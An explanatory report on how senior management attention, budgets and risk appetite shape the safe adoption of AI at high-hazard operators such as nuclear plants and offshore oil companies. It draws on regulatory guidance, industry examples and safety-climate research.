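# Management commitment and investment in AI safety at high-hazard operators

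## High-hazard operators, the AI they use and what their managers control

A regulated operator is a company that a safety regulator licenses or supervises and that is legally responsible for the hazards of the plant, rig, vehicle or service it runs. Examples include nuclear power companies, offshore drillers, chemical manufacturers, railways, airlines and driverless-taxi operators. These companies now use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from drafting risk assessments to steering vehicles. How safely they use it depends partly on the technology and partly on their senior managers, who decide what they focus on, what they fund and how much risk the company will accept.

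### Who answers for the hazard

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at chemical plants, offshore platforms, factories and building sites. HSE calls the person or organisation that creates a risk the "dutyholder", and the dutyholder is legally responsible for managing and controlling that risk. The rule is based on the practical judgement, repeated in HSE's statement on AI, that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it. For example, a chemical company knows how old its valves are and how many people work its night shift, while a software firm that sells one product to many sites usually does not.

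The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, sets objectives and lets the dutyholder decide how to meet them, so it covers AI without amendment. An operator whose use of AI affects safety must assess the risks, including cyber attack, and put controls in place to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Under the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Britain's nuclear regulator treats as a benchmark, the company that holds the licence has prime responsibility for safety throughout the life of a facility and cannot delegate it.

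Section 6 of the 1974 Act places duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. HSE also regulates the use of AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery. A firm that sells a defective AI camera system may therefore break the law, but the operator that installed the cameras still has its own duty.

An operator therefore has to buy well, which British nuclear regulators call being an "intelligent customer". Under *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the company has to identify where it needs outside work, specify that work, set suitable standards, supervise the contractor, and then review and accept the result. ONR says that decisions about the use and management of contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and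 the Deepwater Horizon rig explosion of 2010.

The guide covers all contracted work. Applied to AI, it implies that an operator needs at least a few people who can say what data a model was trained on, where it is likely to fail and what evidence would justify accepting it. Employing them costs money, and Condition 36 of a British nuclear site licence requires the licence holder to maintain enough money and staff to run the site safely.

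### Major accidents and workplace injuries

Major accidents, such as explosions, blowouts and reactor accidents, are rare but can kill many people. Workplace injuries, such as falls, cuts and strains, happen every month in any large company, so managers can count them and compare this year with last. Most sites will never have a major accident, so their managers have no such count and can be tempted to treat the injury rate as a sign of how well the company controls everything else.

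In March 2005 an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, then examined BP's US refineries. According to CBS News, the panel said BP had reduced personal injuries and "mistakenly interpreted" the improvement as a sign of acceptable process safety, which means the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. In its summary of the findings, the US Department of Energy (2007) noted that BP had not built process safety into management decisions or held its managers accountable for it.

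One company's refineries are weak evidence about the rest of industry. In *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) tested whether good everyday safety was linked to fewer large accidents across US chemical facilities. They matched the injury records of 1,086 sites with the accidents those sites had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1996 to 2000, and adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals stored. They found only weak evidence that sites with fewer injuries also had fewer accidents. An evacuation or $100,000 of property damage was enough to count as an accident, which is a low bar compared with Texas City, so the result applies directly to serious chemical releases and only by extension to disasters.

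A later study of construction firms points the same way. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined 17 years of data and found no discernible association between deaths and the rate of recordable injuries, broadly those that need more than first aid. One problem is that the rate is imprecise. A firm with one recordable injury in 200,000 working hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people, has a measured rate of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. Building sites differ from process plants, and a single death differs from a major accident, but a rate too noisy to distinguish one contractor from another is unlikely to predict even rarer events.

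The causes also differ. Gloves and handrails prevent injuries but don't stop a pressure vessel from bursting. HPOG's *Occupational safety vs process safety*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, extends the warning to near-miss reports, because a company may be excellent at collecting them for everyday hazards and still not identify its process hazards. Elliott and colleagues add that managers might not mind, because fewer injuries soon lower a company's compensation costs, whereas the saving from preventing an explosion is hard to see and impossible to date.

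### Five terms and a fuel tank

An example makes the vocabulary of safety management easier to follow. A pipeline fills a large petrol tank at a fuel terminal several times a week. The danger is that the tank overflows and a spark ignites the vapour.

A *barrier* is a technical, human or organisational measure meant to prevent an accident or limit its consequences. At the terminal, a switch near the top of the tank shuts the inlet valve when the fuel rises too high.

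*Assurance* is the testing, analysis, review and monitoring that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. For the switch, that could mean testing it every year and having an engineer read the results.

*Safety culture* means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety in practice. It shows, for example, in whether a night shift stops a transfer when two gauges disagree and no manager is on site. The term came into use after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. According to the IAEA, safety culture includes the commitment of leaders and staff, accountability at every level, and measures that encourage questioning and discourage complacency.

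*Safety climate* is what employees say in surveys about how much priority safety gets in practice. The terminal might ask its staff whether their manager would back them if they stopped a transfer, and find that 60% say yes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, likens climate to a mood and culture to a personality, which lasts longer and is harder to change. EUROCONTROL's questionnaire has 48 questions under eight headings, one of which is "management commitment to safety". The answers record employees' perceptions, which can differ from what managers decide.

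*Management commitment* is the priority that managers' decisions give to safety when it competes with cost, output or speed. For example, a terminal manager shows commitment by turning away a delivery and paying the penalty because the high-level switch failed its test that morning. A safety poster is weak evidence of commitment because it costs almost nothing.

### What AI does at these sites

AI can either advise the people who run a plant or run part of the plant itself. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, proposes four levels of autonomy for nuclear sites, and they suit other industries equally well.

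| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts and leaves the interpretation to people | A language model that retrieves plant documents |
| Advice | Suggests an action, which a person must accept | Predictive maintenance: forecasting which equipment needs attention |
| Limited control | Acts alone within fixed bounds, while a person can veto | Adjusting the flow through one pipe |
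| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems | A vehicle that chooses its own route |

NCC Group gives several reasons why an AI tool that only advises may cause harm, even though a person makes the final decision. People who have seen a tool handle easy cases may trust it on hard ones. A tool can also become less accurate as sensors age or the plant changes, a process known as drift, while its users keep trusting it from habit. And a company may have bought the tool to raise throughput or to employ less skilled, cheaper staff, who may lack the time or knowledge to notice a wrong answer.

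HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. Some came from HSE staff and others from an anonymous online survey that ran from August to November 2024. Health and safety management accounted for 25.9% of the cases, control of plant or equipment for 21.0%, monitoring of people at work for 16.2% and maintenance for 3.6%. The remaining 82, about a third, went into a catch-all category.

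In a finer breakdown of the same cases, generating safety documents was the most common use, at 25.1%. Companies ask language models to draft risk assessments, method statements and the forms that British law requires for hazardous substances. Cameras that detect missing helmets or people in forbidden zones made up 10.1%, and systems that monitor drivers for fatigue and other problems made up 9.3%. As examples of equipment control, the researchers list quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts, a device that stops a refuse lorry's bin lift when a worker stands too close, and models that set fill levels in process plant and monitor for overpressure.

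A bad risk assessment can cause harm later by leaving out a barrier that the site needs. One company in the database uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to write safety documents, and puts its accuracy above 90%. The entry has only "N/A" under "assurance", so the company's protection consists of keeping the tool away from high-risk operations and having managers check every document. The managers serve as the human in the loop, meaning a person who is expected to check an automated system and step in when it fails. Chambers and colleagues worry that staff who leave risk assessment to a model will lose the expertise that such checking needs.

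Some respondents could not say what kind of AI they had. Across the broad categories, between 6% and 11% of answers on technology type were "don't know", compared with 23.5% for computer vision. The researchers suggest that many buyers don't clearly understand the technology in the AI products they purchase, and that users of ready-made camera systems often don't realise these systems use neural networks. They call this a possible governance gap.

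The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It would matter if true, because a company that cannot name the technology is hardly an intelligent customer for it. Computer vision made up about 25 of the 247 cases, so 23.5% is only a few answers. Many respondents were also users with no role in company decisions, and a site supervisor may not know what technology processes the camera feed even when an engineer at head office does.

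The study has wider limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They recruited largely through LinkedIn, and people chose whether to answer, so the percentages cannot be generalised to British industry. The counts are also inconsistent. One passage gives 294 as the number of entries from the survey alone, and another gives it as the total from both sources. Removing 47 invalid entries leaves 247, of which 150 came from the survey. A text-matching program assigned the categories. In a sample of 100, it was right 84% of the time on the broad scheme and 87% on the fine one. It tended to classify descriptions that mentioned several uses as "other".

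The study is good evidence that operators use AI for both paperwork and machinery, but it cannot show how common either use is at the most dangerous sites, where major accidents could occur. Logistics and transport, construction and manufacturing supplied the most cases. Chemicals featured prominently, but mines and quarries barely appeared, and HSE's list of sectors has no entry for nuclear power, railways or airlines. The survey also closed in November 2024, and the researchers expected some answers to be out of date by publication.

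### One decision and three levers

Suppose a chemical company tests its relief valves, gas detectors and shutdown switches at fixed intervals. A supplier offers an AI tool that uses sensor readings and past test results to predict which items need testing and when. The tool may catch equipment that wears out faster than the fixed schedule assumes. It will also postpone tests on equipment it rates as healthy, and most of the saving comes from these postponements. If a planner has to approve each change, the tool gives advice in NCC Group's sense. If its schedule goes straight to the maintenance crew, it has limited control.

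Maintenance is harder to schedule for safety equipment than for a pump. Somebody notices when a pump breaks, but a seized relief valve looks like a working one until somebody tests it or the plant needs it. If each valve seizes at random about once in 50 years and is tested yearly, a seized valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so about 1% of the valves would not open at any given moment. Testing every two years instead would raise that figure to about 2% without changing the injury rate.

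Senior managers can influence this decision through their attention and their budget. They can treat the tool as an ordinary software purchase, or they can ask every month which safety tests it has postponed and whether any planner objected. They can also pay for an engineer able to challenge the supplier, and for a year-long trial in which the old schedule stays in force while the tool makes its predictions, although this delays the saving.

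The third lever is risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that an organisation's leaders decide to accept in pursuit of its goals. The directors might let the tool bring tests forward but never postpone them, or let it postpone them up to a limit. British law narrows their choice through the ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Technology qualification, a trial of the tool against preset criteria in the conditions where it will work, would give them evidence for the decision. In practice the levers are hard to separate. A director who never asks about postponed tests is unlikely to fund a year of parallel running, and without its results the board would have to guess where to set the limit.

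## Where the pressure to adopt AI comes from, and the case for moving quickly

Running an AI tool alongside the old system for a year delays any savings from the tool. Commercial, political and internal pressures to adopt AI make operators reluctant to accept such a delay. Much of this pressure comes from outside the operator, and some comes from targets that its own board has set. Part of it is justified, because accidents that a tool would have prevented may happen while the tool is awaiting approval.

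### Savings

The Norwegian oil and gas company Equinor (2026) reported that AI was worth $130 million to it and its partners in 2025, and more than $330 million in total since 2020. The 2025 figure is over three times the average for the previous five years, which was about $40 million. The company mainly uses "traditional" machine learning on operating data, rather than chatbots, and has identified more than a hundred further uses.

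Predictive maintenance accounts for $120 million of the total. It draws on 24,000 sensors across more than 700 rotating machines. Equinor says this improves safety and reduces the risk of sudden shutdowns, which can force a site to burn off gas. AI also found a solution that no one had considered when planning the third phase of the Johan Sverdrup oil field, saving the partners $12 million. Another tool lets geologists interpret seismic data on the rock layers under the seabed ten times as fast.

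Equinor does not explain how it calculated these figures, which combine savings with "value creation". It also does not say in the announcement whether it deducted the cost of buying, testing and monitoring the tools. The figures can create pressure even if they are inexact, because executives at other companies who read them will wonder why their own company has nothing similar to report.

The nuclear industry is attracted to AI as a way to spend less time on paperwork. NuScale, a US reactor developer, spent more than $500 million and two million labour-hours (roughly a thousand people working for a year) preparing one licence application, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI's nuclear opportunity*. The owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California bought an AI search system to cut the time for finding a document from hours to seconds, according to Communications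 of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

Some of the expected saving comes from having fewer safety staff. The Nuclear Institute's *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy*, an outline by a special interest group within the British professional body, proposes having proportionally fewer people work on safety cases and safety management, with AI to supplement them. A safety case is the set of documents an operator uses to show that it understands its hazards and has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The outline also calls for professional accreditation in AI and ways for staff to report conflicts between an AI output and their own judgement. Those safeguards need experienced people, whom an operator may lose if it shrinks its safety case team.

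### Rivals

Savings from AI become urgent when a company thinks its rivals will get them first. Karl Johnny Hersvik, chief executive of the Norwegian oil company Aker BP, made this argument in *Set to separate winners from losers*, an interview in the journal of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. He called AI a "make or break" issue that would create clear winners and losers. He reasoned that anyone can in principle get the technology, so the advantage goes to companies that apply it quickly and well. On that view, time spent on testing gives competitors a chance to get ahead.

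His main example was a root cause analysis, which traces a failure back to its origin. Aker BP had AI agents repeat an analysis its staff had already done by hand, and the agents reached the same result in 97% less time. This is a single case, and the company already knew the answer. In a new investigation, a wrong answer would be harder to spot and would leave the real cause in place.

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), in *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry*, report that an operator's chief executive called not using AI the biggest risk. The executive, Hersvik, did say this in the interview, adding that he saw no great risk in using it. But he also named cyber security as the biggest risk when a company adopts new solutions, and mentioned information leaks in particular. He warned that industrial data and processes are too complex for AI to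 be used everywhere, and regarded the industry's qualification systems and performance requirements as unchanged. His two "biggest risks" are compatible, since one concerns whether to adopt AI and the other how, but quoting only the first makes him seem less cautious than he was.

Neither of the two is a major accident. Hersvik did discuss AI in safety instrumented systems, the sensors and logic that trigger a response, such as a shutdown, when a reading goes out of bounds. At the time the industry used AI mainly to extract data and support decisions, but he thought it could also help monitor barriers. He said programmers traditionally write fixed logic for each barrier, whereas an AI agent could handle thousands automatically. He accepted that such a system could misclassify events and proposed training it on a limited, verified dataset to reduce the problem. That would remove bad data,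 but a limited dataset also tends to contain few examples of the rare events the barrier exists for. By December 2025, in the industry talk *Digitalization and Automation*, Hersvik (2025) was describing agents that take over tasks people once did.

*Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, from the regulator Havtil, also reports that companies say they are worried about being left behind, and warns that this can lead them to put rapid implementation ahead of safety. This is the judgement of people who supervise the companies, and the paper gives no count of companies or decisions.

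### Suppliers

In August 2026 the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole US nuclear fleet. Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to bring AI into their operations during 2026, and most took it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The excerpt does not define what counts as taking that chance, so "most" might include both plants where every engineer uses an assistant daily and plants with a handful of log-ins. A rival start-up, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. Southern Nuclear, which runs several reactors, has its own Copilot agents for searching past incidents and advising on safety, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*.

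NIVA began with two assistants. One uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches operating experience, the industry's records of past faults and incidents, by meaning as well as by keyword, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). An engineer with a leaking seal might find a similar leak at another plant even if its report used different words. Answers include citations that staff can check. Assistants of this kind are at the lowest level of NCC Group's scale of autonomy.

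Both NIVA and Nuclearn's model work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations, according to IEEE Spectrum. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*, 2026).

A planned third assistant, for troubleshooting, would deal more directly with plant equipment. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it is expected to suggest likely points of failure and take plant staff through a problem step by step, which NCC Group would class as advice. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to a symposium of the US nuclear regulator, scheduled the assistant for the second quarter of 2026. At the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. The launch reports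 give no reason for the delay, which could reflect caution or ordinary software problems.

NIVA is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because nuclear industry organizations back it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to promote safety at its own plants, sponsored the project. The Electric Power Research Institute managed it, and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, contributed expertise. These three bodies and five power companies sat on the oversight committee, and a six-month pilot preceded the launch. Plant managers will have to justify declining a tool with this backing. If they accept it, they still have to decide what staff may use it for and who checks the answers.

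The supplier and its investors gain from wide and rapid use. Atomic Canyon hopes that NIVA will lead to contracts with individual plants, like the one it has at Diablo Canyon, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The chip-maker Nvidia has invested an undisclosed sum in the company. It has a second reason to want more nuclear power, because the AI data centres that use its processors need electricity. Lauderdale told Axios that he saw no way for the industry to expand without generative AI, given the shortage of engineers. He has a product to sell, but the shortage is real, and IEEE Spectrum also describes a skilled workforce that is shrinking quickly.

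There is little published evidence of how well the tool works. Nuclear Engineering International writes that field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors or invented answers, but it gives no error rate and does not describe the test. Austin's slides, by contrast, label every screenshot of NIVA as unverified output.

Consultants add to the pressure. BCG's *AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2025), a guide for oil and gas executives, presents AI and agents as critical to winning in a changing industry. BCG sells advice on adopting them, so the guide is better evidence of what executives hear than of which companies win. In a conference report by JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the head of an AI supplier said customers were discovering they could trust the technology. Gin Kinney, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, wanted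 people to keep the authority to decide wherever AI could cause irreversible harm.

### Boards

A board can turn these pressures into targets. Equinor aims to keep its production on the Norwegian continental shelf at the 2020 level of around 1.2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day until 2035, and describes AI as crucial to its ambition there. Oil fields yield less as they age, so the target becomes harder to meet each year. Once a company has said publicly that its plan depends on AI, a manager who asks for six more months to test an AI tool seems to be delaying the whole plan.

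Equinor's announcement describes no such conflict, and a target can also help safety by attracting money and good engineers. The effect depends on what else the board asks for. If the board sets a deployment date but no safety conditions, it signals to managers that meeting the date matters more than safety.

Hersvik said that upheavals on this scale must start at the top, because a company cannot wait for them to grow from the bottom up. He also saw it as his own job both to drive the technology forward and to manage its risks. It is normal for a chief executive to hold both responsibilities, but it leaves the other directors to ask whether he is fulfilling both.

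### Governments

In Britain, pressure on nuclear operators comes more from the state than from competitors. The prime minister commissioned a taskforce in 2025 to find out how regulation could help the industry build faster without compromising safety. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's head, Fingleton (2025), blamed high costs and delay partly on risk aversion, which arises "because the system punishes failure but cannot reward success". He also found that officials and companies use elaborate procedures to protect themselves, and that neither regulators nor operators have much incentive to serve the public at lower cost.

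Suppose an inspector must decide whether a plant may use a new monitoring system. If the system is approved and fails, there will be an inquiry into why the inspector approved it. If the inspector asks for another year of analysis and the system would have worked, there will be no inquiry, and the company and its customers will bear the consequences of the delay. Asking for the analysis is therefore safer for the inspector's career, even if it adds little to the plant's safety. A cautious safety manager at the plant faces much the same choice.

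Fingleton thinks this distorts how people apply the ALARP test. They concentrate on reducing one risk at one site and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities, and nobody weighs risks across the whole system. He wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. He recommends that company boards refocus their culture on faster, cheaper results while maintaining safety, and that the sector make full use of AI as a tool for safety experts. He denies any intent to weaken nuclear safety and expects simpler processes to improve it.

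The account of incentives is persuasive, but readers cannot easily judge how much harm the incentives do. The taskforce did not directly cite consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies in the main text, partly so that people could speak openly. Fingleton also credits the sector with an excellent safety record, but either excessive caution or the right amount would produce one.

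The argument also transfers poorly to other industries. Commercial companies often reward speed over caution because, as Elliott and colleagues pointed out, savings show up sooner than prevented accidents. A manager who brings in AI early may get the credit and move to another job before any harm occurs. Fingleton himself says that much of the British nuclear industry has little financial reason to cut costs because of its near-monopoly position. An oil company or a driverless-taxi operator already has plenty of financial reasons to do so, and a push for speed that might correct an imbalance at a nuclear site could worsen one on an offshore platform.

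The US government is sponsoring the technology. Under the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an AI programme, Idaho National Laboratory and Nvidia are working to halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026). Their project includes a demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor, which belongs at the top of NCC Group's scale, far above NIVA's document searches.

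The department is also speeding up reactor development. POWER Magazine's *POWERnews* (2026) reported that five reactors in the department's Reactor Pilot Program had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by August 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, getting a construction permit and operating licence for a new US reactor normally takes at least five years. The pilot reactors are evidence of political urgency rather than of what AI can do, but a company that builds on the faster timetable will have less time to qualify any AI it installs.

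### Why delay has victims

People die and get hurt under current working practices, and some AI tools would prevent part of that harm. A robot can inspect the inside of a tank so that nobody has to climb in. A model that detects a failing compressor early lets the crew shut it down before it breaks. The regulator Havtil agrees in *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* that AI can help to reduce risk, although it may also increase it. Driverless-taxi companies use their crash figures to make a similar case. If such a tool works, each month of further testing allows deaths or injuries that it would have prevented, though nobody will be able to identify the victims.

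Conditions at a plant keep changing while its managers wait to adopt AI. Experienced engineers retire, equipment ages, and the knowledge of how the plant dealt with a fault in 1994 may survive only in scanned reports. A search tool that finds the right report could prevent the fault from happening again. A manager who compares the new tool with the plant as it was ten years ago, when it was fully staffed and in better repair, is using the wrong comparison.

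Another reason to start early is to gain experience. Some faults appear only in real use, so a company eventually stops learning from a long trial. Starting with a modest tool also trains the people who will judge the next one. As with any trial, this works only if the company records what goes wrong and is willing to withdraw the tool.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a tool would prevent two deaths a year across an industry. Testing takes 18 months, so waiting for the results would mean three more deaths. But early release might let through a flaw that causes an accident with 20 deaths. If *p* is the probability of an accident like this that testing would have prevented, early release causes 20 × *p* deaths on average. The two options are equal when 20 × *p* = 3, or *p* = 15%. Below that, early release saves lives on average.

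Fifteen per cent is a high threshold. Few engineers would approve a tool that they thought had a one-in-seven chance of killing 20 people, yet on these numbers approval is the better choice. The threshold looks lower for a single plant, because if 100 sites use the tool, a 15% risk overall is an added risk of about 0.15% per site over the 18 months, or one in 1,000 a year.

The answer also changes quickly with the length of the delay and the size of the accident.

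| Delay for testing | Lives lost by waiting | Break-even for a 20-death accident | Break-even for a 200-death accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 6 months | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 18 months | 3 | 15% | 1.5% |

Shorter tests are therefore easier to justify, and a company that wants both speed and safety can spend money on shortening them. Testing is harder to justify when it misses flaws. If it would catch only half of the dangerous ones, the total chance of an accident would have to reach 30% before waiting was worthwhile.

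Other corrections favour waiting. The two deaths a year are a forecast, probably from the supplier, and if the true figure is one every two years, the threshold drops from 15% to 3.75%. An accident may also lead regulators to ban the tool. A five-year ban would lead to another ten deaths, which raises the toll of the accident to 30 and lowers the threshold from 15% to 10%. The sum also leaves out injuries, evacuations, poisoned land, the loss of the plant and who dies. The tool might protect workers who chose a dangerous job and are paid for it, while the accident kills people who live next to the site.

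The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows *p*. A company would estimate it by testing, so a manager who uses the calculation to justify skipping the tests has to guess it. Experience after an early release corrects a bad guess slowly. Even if *p* were 15%, the first 18 months would pass without the accident 85% of the time, so a manager who released early would usually appear to have been right.

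Companies can often release part of a tool first. For example, a company could let the relief-valve tool move tests earlier at once, but let it postpone tests only after a trial. The plant would get most of the safety benefit early and take on little new risk, because every existing test would still happen on time. A company in a hurry will be most reluctant to hold back the postponements, which are both the main saving and the part that most needs the trial. The argument from victims is generally strong for a tool that adds a barrier and weak for one that replaces a barrier or the people who maintain it. It hardly applies to two of Equinor's three main examples, since a delay to well planning or seismic interpretation costs money and endangers nobody directly.

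## Senior management attention and how it reaches the workforce

Suppose a board allows an AI tool to move relief-valve tests earlier but not later. People the directors may never meet have to carry out that decision. A planner must notice when a test drops off the schedule, a supervisor must put it back, and a technician must do the test on a busy shift. The board's attention makes the plant safer only if it changes what these people do, and several layers of management separate them from the board.

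### How workers infer the real priority

The organisational psychologist Dov Zohar, of the Technion in Israel, has studied how priorities pass down through the layers of management. In his model, the process starts when senior managers set several goals at once. For example, they tell a site to put safety first, meet its production target, restart the plant by Friday and spend less on maintenance. Each goal is reasonable, but together they don't settle what the site should do when a safety test would delay the restart.

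Senior management's attention to safety reaches workers through supervisors, who decide when to stop a job and which shortcuts to overlook. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, compared the safety climate of whole manufacturing companies with that of the work groups inside them. Company-wide climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of the group. The two levels broadly matched, but groups within one company also differed, so crews under the same director can learn different priorities. Zohar and Luria attributed these differences to supervisors' discretion.

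Workers learn management's priorities mostly from conflicts between safety and output. When the crew can test the gas detectors and still finish on time, a supervisor can praise safety without giving up any output, so the crew learns little from the praise. They learn more when the test would delay the restart by four hours. If the supervisor waits for the test, they learn that safety comes first, but if the supervisor postpones it to the following week and nobody higher up objects, they learn that output does, even if the company's posters say otherwise.

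Small remarks count too. In slides on his research, Zohar (2014) describes safety messages as weak and short-lived, and notes that workers also notice what a supervisor leaves out. A supervisor who asks every morning how many jobs the crew will finish, but never asks about overdue tests, is ranking output above testing. In *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, Zohar and Luria (2004) studied infantry soldiers and found that groups whose leaders habitually gave priority to safety had a better safety climate.

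Workers act on what they have inferred about the company's priorities. Safe work often takes longer, needs more effort and is less comfortable. In *Production often takes priority over safety*, Kramer reports Zohar's view that acting unsafely can be a very rational decision for workers who believe the company really rewards speed. Telling them to be more careful will not help much if the company keeps rewarding speed.

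### Stated and enacted priorities

Management commitment, as defined earlier, refers to managers' enacted priority, which is what they choose when priorities conflict. This can differ from their stated priority, which is what they say matters most.

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report for the US aviation regulator, explains why the values an organisation states can differ from what its people assume. It uses a theory from Edgar Schein, who divided an organisation's culture into visible signs, stated values and shared assumptions. Mission statements and written policies are stated values. Shared assumptions come from experience, including how the organisation made important decisions and what followed. People take these assumptions so much for granted that neither staff nor leaders can easily describe them, and they are the hardest part of the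 culture to change.

When an operator introduces AI, what senior managers say can differ from what the company rewards. For example, a director might announce that planners may overrule the relief-valve tool whenever they have doubts. If the company then ranks planners by how often they accept the tool's advice, they will soon stop overruling it. The director may have meant the announcement and never have seen the ranking.

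IATA, the airlines' trade association, finds a similar gap in its safety culture surveys. Leadership commitment is consistently among the strongest drivers of overall culture, but staff sometimes experience it unevenly. These findings come from a brochure promoting the surveys, so they are weaker evidence than the research below.

### What the surveys have found

Researchers test the model mainly by asking workers how much priority their managers give to safety and correlating the answers with injuries. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that workers who rate their managers more highly tend to have fewer injuries.

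*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled the existing studies and separated those that measured safety climate before counting injuries. The table gives the results for groups such as crews, sites or whole organisations.

| What employees rated | Correlation with later injuries | Samples | Combined sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | −0.30 | 10 | 431 |
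| Safety reporting | −0.30 | 3 | 139 |
| Management safety practices | −0.09 | 6 | 195 |
| Safety procedures | +0.19 | 4 | 96 |
| Safety communication | +0.19 | 4 | 96 |
| Overall safety climate | −0.24 | 11 | 448 |

Beus and colleagues call management commitment the most robust predictor of injuries. It was the only part of safety climate for which the likely range of results across settings, −0.41 to −0.18, excluded zero. The positive figures for procedures and communication would mean that better ratings went with more injuries. Perhaps managers write more procedures where the work is dangerous, but samples this small can produce odd results by chance.

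The figure for management practices fits poorly with Zohar's model. If workers judge managers by what they do, practices should predict injuries at least as well as a general impression of commitment. They may still do so, because the estimate is uncertain. Before correction for imprecise questionnaires, the figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.35 and +0.19. Still, the best-supported result concerns how committed managers seem to their staff, and nobody in these surveys checked the managers' decisions.

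*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies from workplaces as varied as steel mills, hospitals and shops. Management commitment correlated at −0.21 with accidents and injuries across individuals (3,222 people) and at −0.36 across groups. A stronger result for groups makes sense, because averaging evens out personal moods and a group has enough injuries to measure. But the group figure comes from only 80 groups in three samples.

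Commitment also did not have the strongest link to injuries in their group results. The figures were −0.46 for selection, training and reward practices, −0.38 for safety systems and +0.33 for work pressure, meaning that groups under more pressure had more injuries. Each figure again comes from three samples, so the order means little. The definitions also differ, because Christian and colleagues combined managers' values, communication and actions under "commitment", while Beus and colleagues kept them apart. The two analyses support a link between commitment and injuries, but they give no good reason to think that commitment matters more than training or workload, which both cost money to improve.

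### What a correlation of −0.30 means

Among 100 work groups ranked by how committed their managers seem, a correlation of −0.30 between commitment and injuries means that about 30 of the top 50 would have fewer injuries than the typical group, compared with about 20 of the bottom 50. If commitment had nothing to do with injuries, about 25 in each half would. These figures are approximate because they assume bell-shaped data, which injury counts rarely are. Perceived commitment accounts for about 9% of the variation in injuries (the square of the correlation).

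A difference of 30 versus 20 is worthwhile for a company with hundreds of crews, but it is a poor basis for judging one site. Twenty of the 50 best-rated groups still have more injuries than the typical group, so a director who relied on the rating alone would be wrong about two times in five.

### Whether injuries change the climate

A worker who sees a colleague break an arm may conclude that managers don't care about safety. The injury would then lead the worker to rate the safety climate poorly, rather than a poor climate leading to the injury. Beus and colleagues tested this with studies that measured climate after the injuries. For groups, injuries correlated with later climate at −0.29, slightly more strongly than climate correlated with later injuries. The researchers regard the difference as very small and conclude that injuries and climate influence each other.

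For management commitment alone, the order is reversed. Commitment predicted later injuries more strongly (−0.30) than injuries predicted later ratings of commitment (−0.22). That favours Zohar's account, though the second figure comes from a combined sample of just 120. Measuring commitment first also does not rule out a common cause. A site with worn-out equipment may have cynical staff and frequent injuries every year, so low ratings of commitment in January would predict injuries in June without causing them.

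Some questionnaires introduce another error by asking how dangerous the job is. Offshore drilling is dangerous even under excellent managers, so this question links "climate" to injuries for reasons unrelated to management. Beus and colleagues had experts identify questions that did not belong. In the group studies that measured climate after the injuries, these questions made up 28% of the average questionnaire, compared with 4% in those that measured climate first. The figures in the table above are therefore fairly free of this error.

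Survey results also go out of date. The longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the weaker the link between the answers and injuries became, and the length of the count explained 39% of the differences between studies. A company that surveys its staff before introducing an AI system should not rely on the answers two years later.

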